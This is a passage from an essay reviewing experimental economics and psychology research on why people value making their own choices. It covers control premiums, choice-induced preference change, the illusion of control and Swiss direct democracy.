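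Principals might also have disliked leaving their pay to a random draw. To check this, Ferreira and colleagues ran extra sessions with 172 principals in Rennes and Osaka. Some faced a program that had a 95% chance of choosing one effort level, which they knew in advance. If they had been avoiding randomness, they should have valued the right less when the program was this predictable. In Osaka the difference was small and not significant, and in Rennes they valued the right slightly more.

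### Evidence for independence and power

Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel reached a different conclusion in *Freedom, Power and Interference* (2017). In their experiment, as Ferreira and colleagues describe it, two players face the same two alternatives. Each player knows which alternative pays her more, while the other player's payoff is equally likely to be high or low. Before choosing, one of them states what she would pay to have her own choice carried out. Neri and Rommeswinkel found that independence mattered, but power and freedom of choice didn't. They tested freedom of choice by comparing a menu of two alternatives with a menu of one.

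The two experiments found similar results for power but not for independence. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that self-reliance may crowd out independence. Their principals had already chosen a project and an effort level, whether or not they kept the right to decide, so each had a decision ready. A worker who has finished her plan for July may be equally annoyed whether a manager or a computer error overrides it. Subtracting her annoyance in one case from her annoyance in the other would then give zero for independence, even if she would have minded the manager's interference without a plan.

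In *Preferences for Power* (2020), Elena Pikulina and Chloe Tergiman isolated the desire for power and found that a substantial share of participants accepted lower pay to determine another person's payoff, with no other benefit to themselves. This is compatible with an average near zero in the delegation game, since some people may like deciding for others and some may dislike it. It also suggests that the desire for power is better studied on its own than as part of the desire to run one's own affairs.

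In *On the economic value of decision rights*, Meemann (2023) tested independence again, using pairs of lotteries that participants had marked as equally good. She asked 107 people in Hamburg how much they would pay, up to one euro, to choose between the two themselves. If they didn't buy the right, one of three delegates chose for them: a computer picking at random, another participant, or another participant who knew their attitude to risk.

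In half of the rounds, the lotteries paid out gains. In the other half, participants first received 250 points and the lotteries took some of them away, which left the same final amounts. For example, a prize of 70 points became a loss of 180 from the 250. The table shows the average prices in points, each worth 5 cents, among the 95 people who paid at least once. (The two figures for losses with a human delegate follow from Meemann's other averages.)

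| Who chooses otherwise | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| A computer, at random | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Another participant | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Another participant who knows their attitude to risk | 6.9 | 7.5 |

For gains, the amount people paid to keep the choice did not differ significantly with who the delegate was. Meemann therefore attributes the payments to a wish to determine one's own results, which is close to self-reliance. For losses, people paid less to keep the choice from a computer than from another person, so independence mattered, but only for losses. Meemann also used a delegate who knew people's attitude to risk to test whether they were paying to avoid paternalism, and found no significant sign that they were.

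These differences are one to three points, in groups of 31 to 33 people. The order of the rounds had an effect of similar size. People paid an average of 7.9 points for a choice between gains if they had faced the losses first, and 4.9 if they hadn't. The result for losses therefore needs confirmation in a larger experiment.

Other findings on losses are mixed. Meemann reports that Wang and colleagues (2020) also found that people preferred control less strongly when facing losses than when facing gains. The other chooser was again a computer, and only the description changed between gains and losses. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, who used algorithms as advisors, found that people gave up about as much money to keep a choice over losses as over gains.

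### When the delegate is a coin

In an experiment by Freundt and colleagues, participants would pay an average of 67 points to choose between two equally good lotteries themselves rather than let a stranger choose. When a coin toss replaced the stranger, the average fell to 33 points. The share who would pay anything to choose fell less, from 53.8% to 46.7%, and 31.3% would pay to let the coin decide.

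The drop was larger among the participants whose indifference Freundt and colleagues had measured most precisely. These participants gave up 76 points on average to keep the choice when the delegate was a stranger, but only 15 when it was a coin, which was not significantly different from zero. The coin experiment included only 97 of them, but it gave no clear evidence that they valued choosing when no other person was involved.

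This makes it hard to attribute the whole premium to a dislike of randomness. A stranger's pick between two lotteries is also unpredictable to the participant, so someone who disliked only randomness should have paid about the same in both cases. Freundt and colleagues think part of the difference comes from an aversion to having another person decide.

That is plausible, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because participants weren't randomly assigned to the coin or the stranger. The main experiment ran in 2021 and 2022, while the coin version ran in August 2023 and excluded Americans because of another study. Some of the difference could come from who took part.

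The coin also differs from the stranger in that it has known odds and no intentions, and it may not take the choice away at all. A participant who opts for the coin could see herself as choosing a 50:50 mix of the two lotteries, which leaves her in control of everything except the result of the toss. So the experiment suggests that the delegate's identity matters, but it doesn't identify which feature of a human delegate people mind. It also can't show how people would respond to a device that picks for reasons, as an AI system may.

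The halved premium seems to contradict the French and Japanese results, where replacing a person with a program did not significantly lower the value of the decision right in France and raised it in Japan. The difference between the tasks may explain this. A principal in the delegation game has settled on a project and an effort level and may want to see them carried out. Someone choosing between two equally good lotteries has no such plan, so self-reliance gives her less reason to keep the choice, and the other person's role may matter more. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but there is good evidence that people hold on to a choice more firmly once they have made it.

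### Giving up a choice to avoid making it

Dykstra, Exley and Niederle (2022), in *When Do Individuals Give Up Agency?*, gave online participants a series of investment problems with three to five options each. Participants could pay 25 cents to choose for themselves or let "Pat" choose for free. They knew Pat was another participant whose answers were as typical as possible, but they never saw Pat's choices. The main results cover 674 people and 16 problems.

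Some participants decided whether to keep the choice or give it to Pat when they first saw a problem. Others decided after they had already solved it once. If they kept the choice, some of this second group had to solve the problem again, and the rest had to stick with their earlier answer. Dykstra and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a computer that picked at random in Pat's place.

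| If participants kept the choice, they had to... | Let Pat choose | Let a random computer choose |
|---|---|---|
| solve a problem they hadn't seen before | 55% | 36% |
| solve a familiar problem again | 46% | 36% |
| let their earlier answer stand | 31% | 21% |

With Pat as the delegate, the top and bottom rows differ by 24 percentage points. Familiarity with the problem accounts for 9 of them (55 − 46). The other 15 (46 − 31), almost two-thirds, come from decision avoidance, meaning that people handed over the choice because keeping it meant having to decide. With the random computer, familiarity made no difference, and decision avoidance accounted for the whole effect.

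People were less willing to pay to solve a familiar problem again (middle row) than to get their old answer with no chance to revise it (bottom row), even when the screen reminded them of what they had chosen before. On the usual view of options, the order should be reversed, since Kreps's diner would never pay less for the longer menu. For the same 25 cents, a participant who solves the problem again can either repeat her old answer or change it.

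People in the middle row don't seem to have been trying to finish sooner, because the two groups took about the same time overall (17.0 and 17.5 minutes) and leaving out the fastest tenth of participants didn't change the result. Dykstra and colleagues think people may not trust their first answer enough to repeat it without thinking the problem through again.

A further experiment made some participants say what they would choose in every problem, even when they left the actual choice to Pat, so handing over the choice no longer spared them from deciding. They let Pat choose 43% of the time, compared with 52% for people who could nearly always avoid deciding by leaving it to Pat.

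These percentages don't measure how many people dislike choosing, because letting Pat choose saved 25 cents. Someone who valued choosing at 10 cents would still have handed it over. Participants also cared how good the delegate was, and handed over 17 percentage points fewer of the problems when Pat was the person with the least typical answers. The evidence for decision avoidance is the difference between groups who faced the same fee and the same delegate.

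Decision avoidance may also help explain why the experiments disagree about how many people like to choose. In the delegation game, principals pick a project and an effort level whether or not they keep the decision right, so giving it up doesn't spare them a decision. Ferreira and colleagues found that 89% of their principals placed a positive value on the right. In Freundt and colleagues' experiment, people who hand over the choice avoid having to make it, and only 53.8% placed a positive value on having the choice. The two methods differ in other ways too, so decision avoidance probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

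### Paying for a random choice

Some people pay to leave a choice to chance even when they could easily make it themselves. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, found that 29% of their participants would pay for this, and a later study of theirs found 40%. Freundt and colleagues point out that the 29% is close to their own results, in which 27.1% of people paid to give the choice to a stranger and 31.3% paid to leave it to a coin.

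Agranov and Ortoleva favour the explanation that some people like a mix of two options better than either one alone. Suppose two lotteries are each worth 100 francs to someone, but a coin toss between them is worth 105. She would pay up to 5 francs for the toss. Expected utility theory rules this out because the toss must be worth the average of the two lotteries, which is 100. The same reasoning ruled out preferring a lottery for the kidney.

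Some details in Freundt and colleagues' data fit this account. A person who likes to mix should vary her answers when two lotteries are nearly equal and be consistent otherwise. Among participants with roughly that pattern, 34% would pay to give up the choice, compared with 22% of the most consistent participants.

An obvious objection is that anyone who wants a random choice can toss a coin in her head for free. Freundt and colleagues reply that people may not be able to randomise mentally. Someone who does may also be tempted to overrule the result.

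The results of Dykstra and colleagues are harder to reconcile with a widespread taste for mixing. Participants whose earlier answer would stand could get variety only by letting Pat choose, so a taste for mixing should have led this group to hand over the choice most often, but they did so least often. However, the options in those problems weren't equally good, so such a taste was less likely to affect what participants did.

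The same theory also allows for people who dislike mixing and would therefore pay to choose for themselves. If the participants who paid to choose were avoiding randomness, Freundt and colleagues' main experiment measured attitudes to randomness rather than to choosing. The researchers accept that it can't separate the two. Their best evidence that more than randomness is involved is the smaller premium with the coin.

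### Avoiding blame and grief

People may also hand over a choice to avoid being blamed for it. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let participants choose between a fair and a selfish division of money or leave the choice to a delegate, who would also gain from the selfish division. The people who stood to lose could then punish the participant or the delegate. When the delegate picked the selfish division, they punished mainly the delegate and largely spared the participant who had handed over the choice.

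Someone who expects to avoid punishment by delegating a choice has an instrumental reason to do so, since she may still get the larger share. She resembles Sen's garden party guest, who is happy to have the best chair as long as she didn't take it herself. Her reason would be procedural if guilt about making the choice would lead her to delegate even when nobody could punish her or find out.

In Meemann's experiment, the choice affected nobody else's pay, so participants had no blame from others to avoid. They could still have wanted to avoid blaming themselves for a loss. If they had wanted someone else to blame, another participant would have been more useful than a computer. But they were more willing to leave choices about losses to the computer, and Meemann concludes that they weren't shifting blame onto people.

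In the most painful cases, every option is terrible. In *Tragic Choices*, Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Sheena Iyengar (2009) studied parents of infants whose life support had ended. Parents who had made that decision themselves felt worse afterwards than parents whose doctors had made it. In the laboratory, people who imagined making the decision also reported more negative feelings than people who imagined a doctor making it. Botti and colleagues argue that this is because people who decide see themselves as the cause of what happened.

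Self-reliance is also about being the cause of a result. A worker who planned her own July can enjoy it as her own doing, while a parent who ended a child's treatment has to live with that as their own doing. This suggests that the same motive can give choosing a positive intrinsic value when the options are good and a negative intrinsic value when they are dreadful.

The findings concern how people felt, not what they would have given up to have someone else decide. A mother may grieve more because she made the decision and still believe it was hers to make. If so, choosing lowered her well-being, but an experiment that measured only what she would pay to keep the choice would have shown that she valued it.

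### Stable tastes and changing situations

If people differ in how much they like choosing, the same people should value it highly each time. Ferreira and colleagues found some evidence of this. They measured how consistently their ten games ranked the principals by how much they valued the right to choose. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the results ranged from 0.47 to 0.75, depending on the country and the delegate. Principals who valued the right highly in one game therefore tended to do so in the others, although the ten games were very similar and everyone played them in one session.

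In Meemann's experiment, however, only 6% of participants paid to choose in all eight rounds and 11% never paid. The other 83% paid in some rounds but not others, although the two lotteries were always equally good. The stakes varied between rounds, and those who paid at least once gave an average of 7.7 points when the final amounts were high and 4.6 when they were half as large. In Ferreira and colleagues' French sessions with a human delegate, doubling the stakes raised the value of the right from 30 to 53 points. Both results fit Sandbu's suggestion that a choice has more intrinsic value when more depends on it.

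The effects of losses and of having already decided are also difficult to explain by a fixed taste for choosing. In Meemann's experiment, only the description changed, while the final amounts were identical. In Dykstra and colleagues' experiment, similar people faced the same problems at different stages of deciding. An employer who asks staff whether they want to pick their own leave may therefore find that more say yes in June, when most staff have made plans, than in January.

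How much people value choosing can depend on both a stable taste and the situation. One person may value it more than another in every situation, while both value it less when the options are bad or they haven't made up their minds. To measure how much each contributes, researchers would need to see how the same person responds when a stranger, a program or a coin would choose for them. In the experiments that compared delegates, each participant faced only one kind, so we can't tell whether the people who paid to keep a choice from a stranger would also have kept it from a coin.

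## How having chosen a thing changes its worth to the chooser

Control premiums measure what people will give up for the right to choose, before they know the result. Choosing may also change what the result is worth to them afterwards. Suppose the office worker picked the second week of July for her holiday, and the manager assigned the same week to a colleague. In January the two would have rated the week equally. By June she thinks it is the best week of the summer, while he still thinks it is as good as any other.

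This effect is hard to classify as either kind of value. If she enjoys July more because she picked it, choosing has instrumental value, since it brought her a better result. But nobody could have given her that result by picking the same week for her. She may also be wrong to think her July is better than his.

### Brehm's experiment

Psychologists call this effect choice-induced preference change. Jack Brehm first reported it in 1956, using a method now known as the free-choice paradigm. In a common version, participants rank 15 items, such as art prints, from best to worst. They then choose between two from the middle of their list, often the 7th and the 9th, and rank all 15 again. The chosen item tends to move up and the rejected one down. Researchers add the two movements and call the total the spread. If the chosen item rises two places and the rejected one falls three, the spread is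 five.

The usual explanation, as Lee and Holyoak (2023) note, is cognitive dissonance, an unpleasant tension between thoughts and actions that don't fit together. The rejected print's good points and the chosen print's flaws both conflict with the choice. People relieve the tension by coming to like the chosen print more and the rejected one less. Someone whose manager chose the print has no decision of her own to justify, so on this theory her ranking should not change.

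### How stable preferences can produce the same result

Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the experiment would produce a positive spread even if nobody's preferences changed.

Suppose 100 people each rate print X one point higher than print Y, but 75 of them actually like X two points better and the other 25 like Y two points better. Their ratings are imprecise but right on average, since 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. Everyone chooses the print they really prefer and then rates both again, this time accurately. For the 75 who chose X, the chosen print's lead over the rejected one grows from 1 point to 2, a spread of 1. For the 25 who chose Y, it grows from −1 to 2, a spread of 3. The average spread is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 points, even though everyone likes both prints as much as before.

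The spread is a biased measure because researchers calculate it differently depending on what each person chose, and the choice contains information about what the person liked all along. Chen and Risen's proof assumes that ratings partly reflect preferences, that choices do too, and that ratings contain some error. People who choose X must then, on average, like it more relative to Y than people who choose Y do. If X's average lead over Y stays at one point across the whole group, it must rise above one point among those who chose X and fall below one point among those who chose Y, so the chosen print's rating rises relative to the other's in both groups.

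A control group that never chooses doesn't solve the problem if researchers drop the people who chose the print they had ranked lower, as many researchers have. In the example, they would be comparing the 75 people whose ratings moved apart with a control group that still contained both kinds of people.

Chen and Risen found the same mistake in Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom's experiment with four-year-olds. The children chose between two of three equally rated stickers, A and B, and then between the one they had rejected and the third, C. Those who had rejected B picked it over C only 37% of the time, which looked like evidence that rejecting a sticker makes it less attractive. But a child who picks A over B probably has one of three orders of preference: A-B-C, A-C-B or C-A-B. C ranks above B in two of the three, so we should expect her to pick B about 33% of the time even if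 her tastes never change.

To test their argument, Chen and Risen had one group follow the usual order, choosing between the prints they had ranked 7th and 9th and then ranking the prints again. Another group made the same choice only after the second ranking. The table gives the average spread, in places, between the first and second rankings.

| Experiment | Chose before the second ranking | Chose after the second ranking |
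|---|---|---|
| 80 people, who made 12 choices and would receive one chosen print | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| 100 people, who expected to receive the print they chose | 1.94 | 0.94 |

Choosing can't have caused the spread in the right-hand column, because those participants hadn't chosen yet and didn't know they would. In the first experiment, the two groups didn't differ significantly. In the second, the spread was one place larger among those who chose first, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06). So the experiments show that much of the traditional effect was an artefact, but they don't rule out a real effect as well.

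The proof has a gap. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, call the theorem mathematically incorrect, although they show that it holds in a particular case. The problem appears when we drop the assumption that X's average lead stays the same. If ratings are noisy, a one-point lead may be partly luck, and it will then tend to shrink the next time. Suppose 90 of the 100 people really like X only half a point better and the other 10 like Y half a point better. The 90 who choose X have a spread of −0.5, and the 10 who choose Y have a spread of 1.5. The average is −0.3, so the chosen print seems to lose ground even though preferences are stable. The artefact isn't inevitable, but the group that chose last shows that it did occur with the art prints.

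### Choosing blind

One way round the problem is to have people make a choice that can't reflect their preferences. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) used deception to do this in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* Participants rated 80 holiday destinations by how happy they would be to holiday there next year. The researchers then told them that the study was about subliminal decisions, and that two destinations would flash on the screen too briefly to see consciously. Participants had to press a button for the one they preferred.

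In fact, only strings of nonsense symbols appeared. After each button press, the screen showed two destinations, usually ones the participant had rated equally, with a star over the one she had supposedly picked. The star's placement depended on whether she had pressed left or right, so it couldn't reveal which destination she liked better.

When the 21 participants rated the destinations again, their ratings of the ones they had "chosen" went up. Their ratings of the rejected ones didn't change, although dissonance theory predicts that they would fall.

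In two further experiments, a computer picked the destinations at random, and participants pressed a button only to show which one it had picked. One experiment left out the nonsense symbols, and the other included them in case they had affected people's mood. Ratings didn't change significantly in either. In an analysis of all three experiments, being picked raised a destination's rating only if participants believed they had done the picking.

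These groups were small, with 19 and 20 people in the computer versions, and nobody went on any of the holidays. The participants who chose blind didn't know which destinations were on offer, so they hadn't really chosen, but believing they had was enough to produce the effect.

Sharot and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is dissonance, the unease a person feels if she has committed herself to Greece over Thailand but still rates them equally. The other is self-perception, in which people work out what they like partly by watching what they do. A participant who thinks she picked Greece without consciously seeing it may conclude that she liked it without knowing. She can't learn anything about her tastes from a computer's random pick. If self-perception is right, a pick by a friend who knows her well might also raise her rating, because it would be evidence of what she likes. The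 experiment can't test this because the computer's picks weren't based on any knowledge of the participants.

In Johansson et al. (2013), participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Many didn't notice, and they later tended to prefer the face they wrongly believed they had chosen. The false belief shifted their preferences even though they had looked at both faces and formed a view.

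It is unclear how long such changes last. A similar experiment in Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found no difference in ratings two weeks later. But another study by Sharot and colleagues suggested that the effect of a choice could last more than two years.

### What later studies found

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, complained that journals were still publishing studies with the original flaw. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, later carried out a meta-analysis of 43 experiments that corrected it, with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no sign that journals had published only the successes.

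Chen and Risen's second experiment fits this well. The extra place in the ranking is an effect of 0.38 standard deviations, given a standard deviation of about 2.6 places. An effect of that size can easily miss significance with only 100 people.

The effect may not extend to money, however. Alós-Ferrer and Granic, in *Does choice change preferences?*, used lotteries with real payments and randomised people's first choices without deceiving them. In a large online experiment, they found no sign that having chosen a lottery made people like it more. People may have less room to change their minds about a lottery, which states its prizes and odds, than about a holiday in Greece, where they can dwell on the beaches or on the heat.

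People might also revise their opinions while they are deciding, and some brain-imaging evidence suggests that they do. The office worker may notice, while comparing the two weeks, that July has a music festival. Her colleague didn't notice because he didn't compare them, but he could have done so without having any say in the decision. Deliberation can't explain the blind choices, though, because those participants had nothing to deliberate about.

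### Learning from one's own choices

In most of these experiments, people rate things they haven't yet experienced. In everyday life, people choose repeatedly and see how each choice turns out, and they may learn differently from results they brought about themselves than from other results.

People seem to enjoy having the opportunity to choose even before there is a result. In an experiment reported in *The Inherent Reward of Choice* (Leotti and Delgado, 2011), participants saw a symbol indicating whether they were about to choose for themselves. They liked the symbols that signaled a choice more than those that didn't, and brain scans showed more activity in reward-processing circuits while they waited to choose. This could help explain control premiums, but it doesn't show that the chosen thing becomes more valuable.

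Jeffrey Cockburn, Anne Collins and Michael Frank (2014) tested whether people value an option more when they have chosen it themselves. Participants chose freely within one set of options and had to take whatever the experimenters imposed from another. The experimenters copied every free choice into the imposed set, so each freely chosen option had an imposed counterpart with the same history of wins and losses. Anyone who learned only from those results should have valued the two equally. But when participants later had to pick between them, they preferred the one they had chosen freely. This held for the three options that usually won, but not for options that lost more often than they won.

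Cockburn and colleagues explain this with dopamine, a chemical that signals when a result is better than expected. They propose that the brain amplifies this signal after a free choice, so people learn more from a win when they chose the option than from the same win when someone else imposed it.

Valérian Chambon, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues (2020) ran four experiments with about a hundred participants to study how people learn from good and bad news after free and imposed choices. According to *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020), a summary from the École normale supérieure in Paris, participants gave good news more weight than bad news after free choices but weighted the two equally after imposed ones.

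Models of this kind use a simple rule. If *V* is what a person currently expects from an option and *r* is what she gets, her new expectation is

*V + a(r − V)*

where *a* is the learning rate, the share of the surprise that she takes on board. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and she starts by expecting 0.5. After her own choices, she learns at a rate of 0.4 from good news and 0.2 from bad. After imposed choices, she learns at a rate of 0.3 from both. (These rates are only illustrations.)

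| | Start | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She chose | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.7) = 0.56 |
| Someone else chose | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.65 | 0.65 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.65) = 0.455 |

She has seen one win and one loss from each option, but she now expects 0.56 from the one she chose and 0.455 from the imposed one. The second figure is below 0.5 only because the loss came last. If the loss had come first, the figures would be 0.64 and 0.545. Across the two orders, the chosen option averages 0.6 and the imposed one 0.5.

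The gap doesn't close with experience. If the chosen option goes on winning half the time, her expectation keeps moving up and down around the point where the average gain and loss balance:

*0.5 × 0.4 × (1 − V) = 0.5 × 0.2 × V*

This gives *V* = 0.67 for an option that is really worth 0.5.

Cockburn and colleagues found no preference for chosen options that usually lost, which the simple rule doesn't explain. With the same rates, the value of a chosen option that wins one time in five would settle at 0.33 instead of 0.2, so people should overrate their losing choices too.

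### Habit or bias?

Habit also makes learning rates hard to estimate. Someone who keeps ordering the same lunch may have learned too much from the good lunches and too little from the bad ones, or may simply be in the habit of ordering it. Both produce repeated choices, so researchers fitting a statistical model can mistake one for the other.

Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, simulated people who learned equally from good and bad news but tended to repeat their choices. They fitted the standard model to the simulated data. Even with a model that allowed for habit, the estimates wrongly showed that the simulated people learned more from good news. In one simulated task, the error disappeared only after about 7,000 trials, whereas real experiments usually have 200 to 400.

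They therefore worked out how large a bias habit alone would create in each of ten published experiments, including the four by Chambon and colleagues, and checked whether the observed bias was larger. It was larger in five when they measured the bias as the difference between the two learning rates, and in four when they divided that difference by the sum of the rates. Only one of the four Chambon experiments had a larger bias on both measures. Across all ten experiments, the bias was clearly larger than habit could explain.

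People probably learn more from news that confirms their choices, although the evidence from single experiments is weaker than it first appeared. Vidal-Perez and colleagues tested whether this bias exists, not whether it differs between free and imposed choices. The evidence for that difference, which is what would show that it matters who chose, still comes mainly from the original studies.

### Langer's lottery tickets

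People may value a thing more when they have chosen it because they mistakenly expect more from it. The psychologist Ellen Langer made the best-known argument for this view in *The Illusion of Control* (1975). She sold one-dollar lottery tickets to office workers, letting some pick their own ticket and handing the others theirs. Shortly before the draw, she asked what they would sell their ticket for. Those who had picked their own wanted $8.67 on average, while the others wanted $1.96.

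Every ticket had the same chance of winning. Langer concluded that when a game of chance has features of a game of skill, such as a choice to make, people feel they can influence the result. On this view, the workers who chose their tickets asked for more because they thought those tickets were more likely to win.

But a high asking price doesn't show that the workers misjudged the odds. A worker might have known that her ticket was no more likely to win than any other and still asked for more because she would hate to sell it to a colleague and see it win, especially if she had picked it herself. Anton Kühberger and colleagues (1995) tried to reproduce Langer's result and failed.

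In a related study by Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy (2010), participants decided how much to invest in a gamble that depended on the roll of a die, and many preferred to roll it themselves. They invested no more when they did, which suggests they didn't think their own roll was luckier. The preference disappeared when they had to pay to roll, which suggests it was mild. In the delegation game, too, the illusion of control didn't explain why people valued the right to decide.

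### Telling a created value from a mistake

If the office worker wants more for a ticket she picked, the most direct way to test whether she has misjudged the odds is to ask how likely she thinks it is to win. If she correctly says that any ticket has a one in a hundred chance, her higher price isn't due to a mistake about the odds. If she gives her own ticket a better chance, we can tell her the true figure and see whether her price falls.

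Options with certain results provide another test of why she values a chosen option more. Suppose the only reason is that she learns too much from good news. Once the option always yields 1, there is no bad news to neglect, so her expectation settles at the correct value. If she instead gets a small bonus of pleasure from every win she chose herself, she will still get that bonus when the win is certain. The table uses the learning rates from the earlier example and a bonus of 0.1.

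| How often the option wins | True average | Value if she overweights good news | Value if each chosen win gives a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Always | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |

Participants in a study by Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2022) could either make a further choice or perform an action that a computer selected, and they generally preferred to choose. The published version, *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, compared several learning models. Differences in how optimistic people were about their future choices couldn't explain how this preference varied with the chance of a reward without also adding a fixed bonus for rewards that people obtained through their own free actions.

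That suggests choosing has real value, at least in that task. But the bonus is whatever amount makes the models fit the data, so it could include other factors the researchers left out, as could the intrinsic value in the delegation game.

This kind of mistake can also be useful. In simulations by Chambon and colleagues, artificial agents that learned more from the good results of their own choices earned more than unbiased ones. An agent that overrates its best option is presumably less likely to switch to a worse one after a few unlucky results. Its estimate is still wrong, and would be a poor guide to what the option is worth to anyone else.

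Both tests work best for things like lottery tickets, which have a value we can check. There is no correct answer to how much someone should like Greece. If she likes it more because she picked it, and enjoys her holiday more as a result, her choice has created value. Even then, she may be mistaken about her own tastes. The participants who chose blind might have lowered their ratings again on learning that the screen had shown only nonsense. If so, their new liking for Greece depended on a false belief about what they already liked.

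People can also be wrong about how much they will enjoy something. Sharot and colleagues measured how happy participants expected a holiday to make them. To find out whether people enjoy a holiday more when they have chosen it, researchers would have to ask them again after the trip, and compare those who picked the destination with those who went to the same place because someone else picked it.

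## Evidence from voting, self-employment and group rules

Economists have also studied decisions that people live with for years, such as how their region makes its laws or whether they work for a boss. These decisions have much higher stakes than a choice between two lotteries. But people who have a say usually differ in other ways from people who don't, and they often get different outcomes too.

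### The Swiss comparison

Switzerland's 26 cantons, or states, differ in how easily citizens can overrule their politicians. Citizens can collect signatures to propose a law or to force a vote on one, and some cantons require more signatures or allow less time than others. Frey and Stutzer scored each canton's participation rights from 1 (weak) to 6 (strong). The scores ranged from 1.75 in Geneva to 5.69 in Basel-Landschaft. Frey and Stutzer compared them with a survey from 1992 to 1994 in which 6,124 residents rated their satisfaction with life out of 10.

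Residents of cantons with strong rights were about 0.2 points more satisfied. That alone is weak evidence of procedural utility, because direct democracy may bring policies closer to what residents want. So Frey and Stutzer looked at foreigners, who live under the same cantonal policies but can't vote on them. If only the policies mattered, strong rights should raise foreigners' satisfaction as much as citizens'.

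| | Weak rights (score below 4) | Strong rights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss citizens | 8.18 | 8.40 | +0.23 |
| Foreigners | 7.63 | 7.60 | −0.02 |

Citizens gained 0.25 points more than foreigners, and Frey and Stutzer attribute this difference to procedural utility. The pattern held in a statistical model that controlled for age, health, income, work, club membership, living in a town and the canton's language. In that model, each extra point of participation rights had an effect of 0.097 for citizens and 0.097 − 0.067 = 0.030 for foreigners. The effect was about three times as large for citizens, and roughly two-thirds of it came from the process.

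Comparing the two extreme cantons, Frey and Stutzer estimate that procedural utility makes a citizen of Basel-Landschaft 9.1 percentage points more likely to be completely satisfied with life than a citizen of Geneva. They conclude that participation rights matter more than the full range of income, because the highest income group was only 6.5 points above the lowest. However, the second-highest group was 9.3 points above the lowest, so the conclusion depends on which income groups are compared.

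The "three times" estimate is also very imprecise. The difference between citizens and foreigners is 0.067, with a standard error of about 0.04, so it is not significant at the usual 5% level. The data are compatible both with foreigners gaining nothing from stronger rights and with their gaining as much as citizens do.

### Are foreigners a fair comparison?

The comparison works only if foreigners share equally in the results of direct democracy. If citizens used their votes to favour themselves, stronger rights would bring them better policies as well as a better process. Frey and Stutzer reply that national law, which is the same in every canton, sets almost all economic restrictions on foreigners. They add that earlier research on Switzerland found no serious sign of majorities using ballots to suppress other people's rights.

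It would also be a problem if people became citizens because they valued voting. Who can become a citizen depends mostly on the law, which requires years of residence and knowledge of the language. But some foreigners who qualify don't apply, and they may be the ones who care least about having a vote.

Even if both assumptions hold, part of the 0.25-point gap may reflect foreigners' frustration rather than citizens' enjoyment of their rights. A foreigner may feel more excluded in a canton where her neighbours have a say in everything than in one where nobody has much say. Her frustration would still be a kind of procedural utility, but a negative one.

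### Having the right and using it

Frey and Stutzer also tested whether the benefit came from having participation rights or from using them. They measured use by the average turnout in 45 national ballots and by the number of ballots each canton had held. Neither measure had a clear positive link with satisfaction or showed a clear difference between citizens and foreigners, while the link between participation rights and satisfaction remained.

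They caution that people who enjoy voting probably vote and people who don't probably stay at home. Both groups may be doing what suits them, so we wouldn't expect the voters to be happier. We also can't tell from a canton's turnout whether a particular resident voted.

### The problem of language

Dorn, Fischer and colleagues (2008), in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, retested the Swiss result with newer data and more careful controls for culture, including language and religion. They found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction after controlling for language, and none within the language groups.

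Language matters because participation rights differ sharply between language regions. The five cantons with the weakest rights, Geneva, Ticino, Neuchâtel, Vaud and Fribourg, are mainly French- or Italian-speaking, while every canton in the "strong" group is mainly German-speaking. If German-speaking Swiss are more satisfied for some other reason, or just give higher answers in surveys, strong rights will appear to make people happy even if they don't.

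Comparing citizens with foreigners cancels out a regional difference only if it affects both groups equally, which it may not. Suppose German-speaking Swiss tend to give higher ratings than French-speaking Swiss, while foreigners answer according to the habits of their home countries. Citizens would then score higher in the cantons with strong rights and foreigners wouldn't, which is the pattern in the table. Frey and Stutzer's model allows for language, but it adjusts citizens and foreigners by the same amount, so it can't rule this out.

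A second reanalysis also cast doubt on the original result. In *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2011) used answers from 5,565 people in 2006. None of the 12 models in which they controlled for cantonal culture or finances showed a substantial positive effect of direct democracy on life satisfaction. They also found a correlation of 0.82 between a canton's participation rights and its linguistic culture, which makes the effects of the two very hard to separate with only 26 cantons. These studies leave little reason to believe that participation rights have a large effect on happiness, though they don't prove that there is no effect.

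Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter also object to using foreigners as a comparison. In their survey, foreigners were less satisfied with life than citizens but more satisfied with Swiss democracy, which is odd if being excluded from it makes them less happy. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Frey and Stutzer's argument depends on how the gap between citizens and foreigners varies between cantons, and they allow for foreigners being less happy in general.

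A more modest link remains. People in cantons that held more ballots tended to be more satisfied with how democracy works. Going from one ballot a year to 12 was associated with a rise of 0.4 to 0.5 points out of 10, though the estimate was uncertain and in some models could have been zero. This seems more plausible to me than an effect on happiness in general, since, as Stadelmann-Steffen told Swissinfo, politics plays a secondary role in most people's lives.

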